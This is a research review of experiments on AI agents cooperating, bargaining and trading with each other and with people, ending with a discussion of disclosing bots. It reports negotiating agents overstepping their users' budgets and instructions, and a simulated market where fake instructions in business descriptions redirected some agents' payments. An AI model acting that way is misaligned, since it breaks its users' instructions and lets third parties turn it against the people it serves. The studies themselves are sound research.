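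In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of different language models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put in a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed therefore returned 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points and the pair together gained 0.6. The experimenters told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself.

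The table shows how much the model's own name changed its average contribution per round, over 100 games for each label. In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and no longer repeated the opponent's name every round.

| Model | Both told to serve the common good: first experiment | Second experiment | Both told to maximise their own points: first experiment | Second experiment |
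|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the second experiment, most of the differences nearly disappeared and several changed direction, though Long and Teplica call them slightly less pronounced. The first-round results are the most informative because neither model has seen the other play, so only the label can affect contributions. In the first experiment, the label changed first-round contributions by 2 to 3 points for every model except Llama 4. In later rounds, the label's effect is harder to separate from the effect of the partner's behaviour, since a model that contributes less because of the label also gives its partner a reason to contribute less.

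In a third experiment, four copies of one model played together, so the label describing them as copies was true. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to serve the common good gave up to 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing with copies, the opposite of the first experiment's result. Seeing its own name can change how a model plays, but the direction depends on details of the prompt and the game. None of these experiments labeled the other players as human.

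### Cooperating with something similar

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma, giving them a score for how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 percent, instead of a name. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six models switched from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 but never at 100. Each rate comes from only ten answers, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

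The models' written reasoning suggests why they switch. Many treat the score *s* as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 70, mutual defection pays 30, and a lone defector gets 100 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the other player always defects when not matching the model's choice, cooperating is worth 70*s* and defecting is worth 30, so cooperation is better when *s* is above 43 percent. If the other player instead does the opposite of the model's choice, defecting is worth 30*s* + 100(1 − *s*), and the threshold rises to 71 percent.

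Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, even if the two usually match. The reasoning is more plausible for two copies of one program than for two people. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise, and some models cooperated after reading only that a score existed but was unavailable. A dishonest counterpart could exploit this by claiming to be similar and then defecting.

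Only one of these experiments on cooperation and sharing compared human and AI labels. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents. When the instructions described the other group as human, this favouritism was no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to a learned norm of treating people fairly, and warn that the norm may fail when an agent doubts that its counterpart is human. An agent could therefore treat an anonymous person online less fairly.

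### When nobody knows who is who

*Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024) describes 37 debates about the best diet, with up to six players each. Ten debates had only people, ten had only agents, and 17 had both. The people didn't learn that agents were taking part until the end. They changed their opinion after 13 percent of conversations with another person but only 3 percent of conversations with an agent. Agents changed theirs after 32 percent of conversations with a person. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now very old, so the persuasion figures are weak evidence about current models. Hiding the agents' identities is still a useful design, because it shows how people respond to agents' behaviour without the influence of a label.

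In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models cooperated more with counterparts that played generously or had a good reputation. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports that most models closed more deals with opponents from their own model series, and suggests that similar training produces compatible negotiating styles.

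*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different providers and generations play competitive games in similarly rational ways but differ in how they cooperate. Knowing only that a counterpart is an AI is therefore not enough to be sure whether it will cooperate.

### A taste for machine-written text

Writing style can affect an agent's choices even if nobody says who the author is. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The models then chose between items described by a person and by a model, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants also chose between such pairs, with six assistants judging each set of items.

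| Items, and the model that wrote the text | Models chose the model-written version | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people matters because GPT-4 might simply write better descriptions. Better writing can't explain the product results, since people mostly preferred the human version. But the gaps for papers and films are much smaller, and Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that six human assistants are too few to establish a human baseline.

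Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data to see whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. The extra preference for their own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with an error range of −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. The models seem to share a preference for model-written text in general, so a seller can appeal to many different shopping agents with one machine-written description.

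Whether a GPT-4 description increases sales depends on how many buyers use agents. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, one with a GPT-4 description and one with a human description, and buyers choose as in the first row of the table. If a fraction *a* of buyers use agents, the GPT-4 version gets 0.89*a* + 0.36(1 − *a*) of the sales. It outsells the human version once *a* exceeds about 26 percent, so sellers who write for people can lose business even when most buyers still choose for themselves.

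Order matters as well as style. When Llama 3.1 chose between products, it picked the first one listed 73 percent of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders so that this bias favored neither author, but a real shop has to list one product first, which could give that product an advantage.

### What a weaker negotiator costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and they could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

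The seller's choice of model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model changed the discount by at most 2.6 percent of the retail price, while with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 percent. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

GPT-4o-mini earned the most per sale, but it closed so few deals that its total profit suffered. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports on a large competition between negotiating agents, finds a similar tradeoff. Warm agents were more successful overall, while dominant ones got a larger share of the value in the deals they made.

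Some agents also broke their users' instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers sometimes exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and sellers sometimes sold below cost. Buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, despite instructions to get the lowest price they could. A user could counter this by giving the agent a budget below the real one, but might then miss a deal.

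Counterparts can exploit an agent's bargaining habits once they know them. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several models acting as sellers revealed early on the lowest price they would accept, despite instructions not to. People playing the same game settled at about $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000, the seller's minimum, whether they were buying or selling. That price is very good for a buyer, but as sellers the two models got about $5,000 less than people did.

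Delay reduces the value of a deal even when both sides eventually agree, and agreement rates don't measure that loss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents bargaining over supply contracts with a theoretical pair of fully rational negotiators. The agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds, while the rational pair took 1.25. The agents achieved 95 percent of the possible gains before losses from delay and 66 percent after them, while the rational pair kept 96 percent.

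### A market that rewards the fastest reply

Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which agents acting for up to 100 customers dealt with agents acting for 300 businesses. Customers wanted particular dishes or building services, along with features such as parking. Their agents could search, ask questions, compare offers and pay. When the search returned the three best matches for every request, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers.

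As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses, and some chose worse ones from the longer list.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. This tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

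Taking the first offer costs nothing if all the offers are equally good. Suppose, though, that three restaurants charge $10, $11 and $12 for the same meal and reply in random order. An agent that compares them pays $10, while one that takes the first offer pays $11 on average. If the most expensive restaurant buys faster software and always replies first, the second agent pays $12 every time. Restaurants then have more reason to reply faster than to lower their prices, and a restaurant where a person answers the messages has almost no chance of getting the order. Making the agent wait for several offers before it pays would remove most of the advantage of replying first.

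Some businesses in the simulation cheated by inventing awards or writing fake instructions to the customer's agent into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the fake instructions often redirected every payment to the cheating business. The customers and businesses were invented, the models date from 2025, and every participant was an AI agent. Bansal and colleagues suggest letting people trade in the same market, but did not test this.

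### Groups that behave differently as they grow

Testing agents in pairs may not reveal how thousands of them will behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, studied this with the naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list and earn a reward if their words match. They see only their own recent rounds and don't know that they belong to a group. Over many rounds, the whole group can settle on one word as a convention.

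The study used groups of two to a million agents. Each group consisted of copies of one of four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Llama 3.1 70B) and included no people. In a statement from City St George's, University of London, Quadir describes three ways a group's choice departed from its members' individual preferences. Interaction could strengthen a slight preference until almost every group reached the same result, create a preference among agents that had none, or reverse the one they had.

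Part of this is simple statistics. If each agent in a group of 11 has a 52 percent chance of choosing the word "red" first and otherwise chooses "blue", "red" starts with a majority about 55 percent of the time, so chance largely decides which word gets ahead. In a group of 10,001, "red" is practically certain to start ahead, and it will win if agents copy whatever has worked. In the tests, larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair. The group size at which the outcome became effectively certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

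A reversal, where a group moves away from the word its members individually prefer, requires another factor, such as agents giving up one word more readily than the other after a failed match. Individual Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". The reversal didn't appear in smaller groups, so a test with five agents would have missed it.

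The study is strong evidence that results from one group size can't be assumed to hold at another. It gives little indication of what would happen in a mixed population. People might break up a convention among the agents or adopt it themselves, and agents running on different models might not converge in the same way. The rewards and word lists are also far simpler than anything on a real platform.

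### Measuring effects on people when accounts are anonymous

Suppose an online platform wants to know whether a new feature makes people more active, but half its accounts are secretly AI agents. It shows the feature to a random selection of accounts and compares them with the rest. If people become more active and the agents become less active, the two effects can cancel out, leading the platform to conclude that the feature does nothing.

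*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) offers a way to avoid this problem without determining whether any individual account is human. The platform needs only an estimate of each account's probability of being human, for example from software that looks for signs of automation. These estimates may be unreliable for single accounts, but their average over a large group approximates the share of people in it.

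In the simplest case, two groups are enough. Suppose the feature raises activity by 0.5 in a group that is 90 percent human and lowers it by 0.3 in a group that is 10 percent human. The effect rises by 0.8 over 80 percentage points of human share, or 0.1 for every 10 points. Extending the line gives an effect of 0.6 in an all-human group and −0.4 in an all-AI group.

This calculation ignores interaction. People who see the feature may post more, which changes what everyone else sees, including accounts in the comparison group. The full method therefore follows average activity over time with this equation:

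group's activity = *b* + *dx* + α*X* + β*Y* + γ*XY*

Here *x* is the share of the group that sees the feature this round, *X* is the share of the whole platform that sees it, and *Y* is the platform's average activity in the previous round. The baseline *b* and the direct effect *d* are averages of separate values for people and AI agents, weighted by the group's human share. The last three terms represent the influence of other accounts.

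1. Sort the accounts into groups that differ in their expected human share and in how often they saw the feature.
2. Find the values that make the equation fit all the groups' activity best.
3. Use those values to predict people's activity if every account saw the feature and if none did, and subtract.

Overman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dating forum with 200 accounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for all of them, with instructions to be optimistic as the 100 "humans" and cynical as the 100 "bots". The new feature was a success story about a couple who had met on the site. Each account could respond to up to four threads per round. The story raised the humans' average number of responses by 0.505 and lowered the bots' by 0.418, so the average over all accounts rose by 0.043. Standard methods gave estimates near zero. At the middle of three levels of classifier quality, the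 new method's average error was 0.037.

The test shows that the cancellation problem can be solved in principle, but the researchers built the opposite reactions into the simulation, and it contained no real people. The estimates also varied in accuracy. In the last round, the most accurate classifier produced the largest error, −0.159, or almost a third of the true effect. The researchers attribute this to sharper probabilities, which left less variation in the groups' estimated human shares.

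The paper's equation also uses the same α, β and γ for every group, even though its assumptions allow people and AI agents to react differently to what other accounts do. If the reactions do differ, the estimate for people can be wrong no matter how many accounts the platform has.

The probabilities have to be right on average, which is hard when agents are trying to pass as people. In the two-group example, suppose the group thought to be 90 percent human is actually 70 percent human, because the classifier mistook some agents for people, while the other estimate is correct. The effect then differs by 0.8 between groups whose human shares differ by 60 percentage points, and the true effect on people is 0.9 instead of 0.6. A platform could check for such errors by verifying the owners of a random sample of accounts and comparing the results with the classifier's estimates.

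## How machines change cooperation among people, and whether to disclose them

Drivers who meet on the same narrow street every day often take turns giving way, without ever agreeing to. The arrangement depends on each driver noticing what the other does. Driver assistance can disrupt it even when people are driving both cars.

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this with small robot cars. In the experiment, 150 pairs of people drove the cars over the internet, watching the road through onboard cameras. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road, so at least one had to swerve off it to let the other pass. A car that left the road lost 75 percent of its speed. Most pairs played ten rounds under the same conditions. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round, less if they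 were slow and nothing if they took more than 30 seconds.

Some cars only gave a warning when another car was close. Others also stopped automatically, once, at a fixed distance, and then left the driver to decide what to do. A third group swerved automatically at the last moment if the driver didn't, and a fourth had both automatic braking and automatic steering. Half the pairs could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew that they did.

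### How automatic steering changes the game

Suppose, for illustration, that a driver gains 10 points from a clear run, loses 4 by swerving by hand, and loses 3 if the car swerves automatically. The table shows one driver's result.

| The driver's choice | If the other goes straight | If the other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6 | 6 |
| Go straight, no automatic steering | 0 (a crash) | 10 |
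| Go straight, both cars with automatic steering | 7 | 10 |

Without automatic steering, this is a game of chicken, and each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. Two drivers who take turns going straight average 8 each, compared with 6 if both always swerve. With automatic steering, going straight is better whatever the other driver does. Taking turns would still give each driver more than 7, but the driver whose turn it is to swerve can do better by going straight.

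The next table gives the percentage of rounds with each result.

| Assistance | One driver gave way (no messages) | Drivers took turns (no messages) | Drivers took turns (with messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 5.3 | 24.7 |
| Automatic braking | 48.6 | 7.3 | 32.0 |
| Automatic steering | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | similar to braking alone | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Automatic braking made people give way more often, probably because it slowed the cars and gave each driver time to see what the other was doing. The small increases in turn-taking could be due to chance. Drivers with automatic steering approached faster, so even when one of them swerved early, the other usually had no time to benefit. They also communicated less, sending at least one message only 15 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for drivers without assistance.

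Each figure comes from only 15 pairs. A pair that takes turns in all ten rounds adds 6.7 percentage points, so four pairs could account for the whole 24.7 percent. The zeros for automatic steering are more reliable, because none of the 30 pairs took turns.

Losing the turn-taking may not have done any harm. Shirado and colleagues had predicted that automatic steering would make pairs worse off, but it raised their earnings. With messages available, drivers earned an average of 65 cents a round with automatic steering and 56 cents without assistance. Those with automatic steering even earned more than the pairs who took turns successfully. This suggests the automatic swerve cost very little. If it cost 1 in the example instead of 3, two drivers who both went straight would get 9 each, and taking turns would lower their earnings.

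The drivers cared about more than money, though. In a survey after the game, those who had earned more were more satisfied with themselves but not with the other driver. They were more satisfied with the other driver when that person had given way to them.

The cars with both systems provide better evidence that assistance affects more than drivers' payoffs. These cars stopped first and then swerved at a quarter of their speed, so an automatic swerve left drivers worse off than a manual one, and taking turns gave the best result. Drivers still took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds when they could send messages, compared with 24.7 percent without assistance. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers no longer saw the encounter as a shared problem. Another possible reason is that failing to coordinate now led to a small loss instead of a crash, so drivers had less reason to try.

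### Whether the effect lasts

Thirty of the pairs changed equipment halfway through, after five rounds. Fifteen went from no assistance to automatic steering and soon gave way much less. The other 15 lost automatic steering, and in the last five rounds they gave way no more often than Shirado and colleagues estimate they would have if they had kept it.

This is evidence of a delay in recovery, but five rounds are too few to show how long the delay lasts. Taking turns requires one driver to give way first and the other to give way in return, so a pair needs several rounds to form the habit. With so few pairs, the experiment could also have missed a modest recovery.

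The results apply most directly to people who meet repeatedly, such as neighbours on a narrow lane. On a busy road, the driver who gives way will rarely meet the same person again. The experiment also leaves out the most common case in mixed traffic, where only one of the cars has the system. The driver without it could go straight and rely on the other car to swerve, much as pedestrians can rely on a robotaxi to stop.

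### Real cars and virtual ones

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared the robot cars with a virtual copy of the same road. The 240 participants were tested in pairs, and everyone knew whether their car was real. The table gives the percentage of rounds with each result when the cars had no automatic steering.

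| Result | Virtual cars | Real cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, no messages | 18.7 | 11.3 |
| Crash, with messages | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| Took turns, no messages | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Took turns, with messages | 17.3 | 24.7 |

People crashed less with real cars than with virtual ones, but they took turns more only when they could also communicate. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting. The figures for real cars almost match those from 2023, so most of the new evidence comes from the virtual cars.

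The difference matters for research on mixed traffic, which relies heavily on driving simulators. If people behave differently when they know a car is virtual, a simulator may exaggerate how often they crash and understate how much a wave or a flash of the headlights helps. But the real cars in this experiment were palm-sized, and nobody was in danger in either setting.

### Random moves that help a group

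Machines can also help people coordinate. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) used a puzzle in which 20 players on a network each choose one of three colours. The group succeeds when no two linked players have the same colour. Players see only their neighbours, and everyone earns more if the group finishes quickly.

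A group can get stuck even when every player chooses sensibly. Suppose two linked players are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. If either player changes colour, one clash just replaces another. Someone else has to change first, but that person may have no clashes and so no reason to change.

In some games, the researchers replaced three of the 20 people with bots. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot picked the colour that minimised its own clashes, but some bots picked at random 10 or 30 percent of the time. The researchers also varied whether they placed the bots in positions with many neighbours, in positions with few, or at random.

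Bots helped most when they acted randomly 10 percent of the time and had the most neighbours. With these bots, the median time to finish fell 55.6 percent, from 232 seconds to 103, and groups solved 17 of 20 games within the five-minute limit, compared with 20 of 30 without bots. Bots with no randomness made people's choices more rigid, so clashes that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. Bots that acted randomly 30 percent of the time unsettled the whole network.

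The bots that acted randomly 10 percent of the time also reduced these stubborn clashes between people who had no link to any bot, so they changed how people played with each other. People were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were more random, even though some randomness helped the group.

The study had 4,000 participants, but only 20 groups tested each type of bot. Of the nine combinations of randomness and position, only this one made groups clearly faster than groups of people alone (*p* = 0.015). With nine comparisons, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in eight. The finding is more believable because groups without bots also did best when their best-connected members occasionally made choices that increased clashes.

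In a further experiment with 340 people, the bots in the colour game worked about as well when players knew about them. Everyone in that game wants the same result, so people have nothing to gain by taking advantage of a bot. Bots also worked about as well when players knew about them in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), where they increased cooperation by changing who was connected to whom.

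### Choosing the rule in advance

Automatic steering removed the danger of a crash but still let people make their own choices from moment to moment. People may behave differently when they set a machine's rule beforehand. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied this in 2019 in five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, which Carne summarises in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*.

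Participants chose whether to run a car's air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to help the environment. They left it off more often when programming an automated car in advance than when deciding as drivers. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, this was true however selfish or selfless people considered themselves. Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish.

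The researchers attribute the effect to planning ahead, which makes immediate rewards stand out less. The discomfort of sitting in traffic on a hot day is hard to ignore, but it matters less to someone choosing a setting at home. The effect persisted when people could reprogram their cars during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract game without cars. Participants adjusted their programs in response to others' behavior, so choosing in advance did not make them cooperate unconditionally.

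*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people handed their decisions to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents, and participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

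These results are encouraging about car owners, but, as Carne reports, the researchers point out that governments and manufacturers may share the decision. A manufacturer that competes for customers has a reason to favour the person in the car. Turning off the air conditioning is also the same sacrifice whatever other drivers do, whereas a driver whose car always gives way may lose more time as others learn to expect it.

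### Why more cooperative agents can be worse

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) presents a mathematical model of agents that encourage people to cooperate, in which the optimal number of agents is well below the maximum possible.

Each member of a network has *k* neighbours. In the simplest version, a cooperator loses *c* for each human neighbour and gives that neighbour a benefit *b*, while a defector gives nothing. The researchers replace a randomly chosen share of the people with either neutral or tit-for-tat agents. Neutral agents neither give nor take anything. Tit-for-tat agents give cooperators the payoff of mutual cooperation, *b* − *c*, and give defectors nothing.

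Behaviour spreads by imitation. At each step, one randomly chosen person copies a human neighbour, who may be a cooperator or a defector. The chance of copying a particular neighbour is proportional to

e<sup>βπ</sup>

where π is that neighbour's total payoff and β sets how much payoffs matter. Very occasionally, someone picks a behaviour at random instead. The agents never change, and nobody copies them.

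Without agents, people cooperate more than half the time in the long run only if *b*/*c* is greater than *k*. With *k* at 4 and *b*/*c* at 3.5, cooperation falls just short. The share of agents needed to tip the balance is

(*kc*/*b* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

for tit-for-tat agents, which here is about 5 percent. For neutral agents it is *b*/*c* times as large, or about 17 percent. The following table applies the paper's main formula to this case, with 800 network positions and β at 0.002.

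| Share of agents | People's cooperation with neutral agents | People's cooperation with tit-for-tat agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 20% | 51% | 69% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 60% | 55% | 73% |
| 80% | 53% | 61% |

Cooperation peaks when tit-for-tat agents make up about 41 percent of the network, or when neutral agents make up about 48 percent. The formula matches simulations well until agents make up about 50 percent of the network, but less well beyond that, when few people remain.

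Neutral agents help cooperation as empty places would, by reducing contact between cooperators and the defectors who would exploit them. This effect doesn't depend on the agents' intelligence. Tit-for-tat agents also reduce this contact, and they make cooperators better off than defectors, so other people are more likely to copy the cooperators.

Cooperation declines at high shares of agents because of how people learn. Someone with two or more human neighbours can copy the more successful one, but someone with a single human neighbour can copy only that person, even if that person is doing badly. About 18 percent of people have fewer than two human neighbours when agents make up 40 percent of the network, and about 82 percent do when agents make up 80 percent. Payoffs then have little influence on behaviour, and cooperation drifts back towards 50 percent, the level that chance would produce.

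In this model, extra agents isolate people from the cooperative examples they would have copied, rather than making them selfish. This result assumes that nobody copies an agent. If people did copy cooperative agents, each additional one would provide another good example, and the best share of agents could be higher. Fu and colleagues treat that case as an extension of the model.

Other assumptions affect the numbers. With β at 0.002, a neighbour who has earned 3 points more than another is only 0.6 percent more likely to be copied. Real people may pay far more attention to success, or may work out what to do without copying anyone. The formula also assumes that people experiment so rarely that almost everyone behaves alike at any moment. A figure of 78 percent therefore means that for 78 percent of the time almost everyone cooperates, not that 78 percent of people are cooperating at once.

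The model counts only the cooperation of the remaining people, so a network with 80 percent tit-for-tat agents scores poorly even though those agents reward every cooperator they meet. Fu and colleagues also ran simulations with agents controlled by language models and again found a threshold and a best share of agents, but the "people" were still simulated. These results are a reason to check whether adding agents leaves people enough contact with each other, not to treat 41 percent as a target.

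### When bots pass as people

Some agents work well when people know they are machines, but others do better when people take them for human. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. They told about half the participants the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

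The bot used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection. People cooperated with it in 46 percent of rounds, compared with 41 percent when the partner was really a person. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not the belief was true.

A bot that people took for human therefore did best. At first, a bot that people knew was a bot did worse than a known human. It caught up only because cooperation between people declined over the game, while the bot's partners kept cooperating at the same low level. Another 190 participants were told that people generally do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

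Part of the lasting gap may come from the bot's own learning. S++ initially sets its expected payoff to that of mutual cooperation and lowers it when its partner defects. As the expected payoff falls, S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation again. People defected more when they knew their partner was a bot, so the bot's expected payoff fell further. If the bot had kept trying, more of them might have cooperated.

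### When people can choose their partner

In many real situations, people can choose whom to deal with and learn from the result. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three experiments with 975 participants. In each round, one person, the selector, had 10 points and met two candidates, each of whom could be a person or a bot running on GPT-4o. The selector could ask them both one question, then either keep the points or invest them in one candidate. An investment grew to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return.

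In the first experiment's mixed groups, the bots were much better partners than people, returning 19.1 points on average compared with 11.4, and keeping their promises more reliably. They were also easy to spot, because their replies were about two and a half times as long. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95 percent of the rounds where one was available.

But selectors who didn't know there were bots in the game never learned this. They chose people 45 percent of the time and bots 41 percent. They expected almost the same return from each, overestimating people by 1.4 points and underestimating bots by 5.4. They expected more from people after a good experience with a bot, and less from bots after a bad experience with a person. Selectors made the most profitable choice in 57 percent of rounds, compared with 68 percent in groups without bots, even though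 better partners were now available.

In the second experiment, everyone was told that some candidates might be bots, and in half the groups the bots were marked. The table shows how often selectors in the marked groups chose each kind of partner. In the remaining rounds, they chose no one and kept their points.

| Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|
| First two | 36% | 53% |
| Last five | 54% | 39% |

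Selectors preferred people at first, even though they expected bots to return at least as much from the start. They seem to have simply preferred dealing with a person until they saw how much it was costing them.

Both differences in the table are only just statistically significant, but a third experiment with 18 rounds found the same reversal. In that longer game, bots also overtook people when their identity was hidden, but for a different reason. Selectors who kept misjudging candidates more often kept their points instead of investing them, and investments in people fell more than investments in bots.

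Human candidates made little effort to win selectors back. In the second experiment, those in the marked groups returned less as they lost business, which protected their earnings for a while. But their earnings fell in the second half of the longer game. A person who returned more could not build a personal reputation, because the game was anonymous and selectors could learn only about people in general. A market that showed individual ratings might give people a better chance to compete.

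### Why disclosure had different effects

Disclosure lastingly reduced cooperation with the bots that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested, but it eventually helped the bots in the partner-choice game. One likely reason is that someone who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives up a chance to gain at the partner's expense, while a selector who chooses a generous bot makes a profitable investment. This explanation fits the earlier finding that people trust AI agents about as much as they trust other people but reciprocate less.

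The bots also differed. GPT-4o was generous from the start and could not learn during the game, so selectors' early reluctance to choose it didn't make it less generous. Its owners had given it no instructions about how much to return. A company that wanted its bot to make money would probably have it return much less, and people would then learn from the labels to avoid it.

Labelled machines can also reduce the bias against them by how they behave. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) found that people cooperated as much with a machine as with a person if its virtual face showed cooperative emotion, such as joy after both sides had cooperated. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) found that language-model agents could close the gap in cooperation between machines and people by acting fairly, but not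 by acting selfishly or altruistically. People may take advantage of machines that are always kind, which would explain why the altruistic agents failed.

The size of the penalty in any one experiment is a poor guide to its size in real services. More than 160 studies have examined how people cooperate with machines, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, and they differ greatly in what participants are told about the machine's earnings. In some, participants are told that a person receives the money, in others that nobody does, and in others they are told nothing. People probably have fewer scruples about taking money that would otherwise go to nobody.

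### The argument over disclosure

The efficiency argument against disclosure is that labeling a bot can make both sides worse off. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more, so prejudice against bots reduced people's own earnings. The researchers suggest that people might reasonably accept a general policy that lets some machines hide what they are. People would have to agree to it in advance, because a bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot.

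The paper compares this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, which reduced discrimination and helped them hire better musicians. The comparison is limited because a screen hides something irrelevant to how well a person plays, while knowing whether a partner is a bot can be very useful. In the partner-choice game, knowing this helped people predict a difference of almost 8 points in the return on a 10-point investment.

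Hidden bots can also harm people who never deal with them. Selectors who didn't know about the bots expected too much of human candidates because they attributed the bots' generosity to people. If the bots had been dishonest, the selectors would presumably have blamed people instead. Concealment works only while most people assume that a stranger is human. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated less with real people whom they believed to be bots, so widespread suspicion would probably lower cooperation between people.

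Another argument for disclosure doesn't depend on results. People may want to know whether they are confiding in a person, even if a machine would give them the same answers. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), argues that people have a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He adds that the benefits of dealing with another person are hard to measure and easy to overlook when efficiency is the goal.

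On balance, the case for disclosure is stronger than the case for concealment when people deal with a stranger's agent, especially if money is involved. The evidence for concealment comes mainly from a game in which the hidden bot behaved well, and a rule that permits concealing helpful bots also protects harmful ones. The arguments are more evenly balanced for automated cars. A visible marking helps people learn what to expect from these cars, but it also shows impatient people which ones they can safely cut in front of.

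### What the law requires

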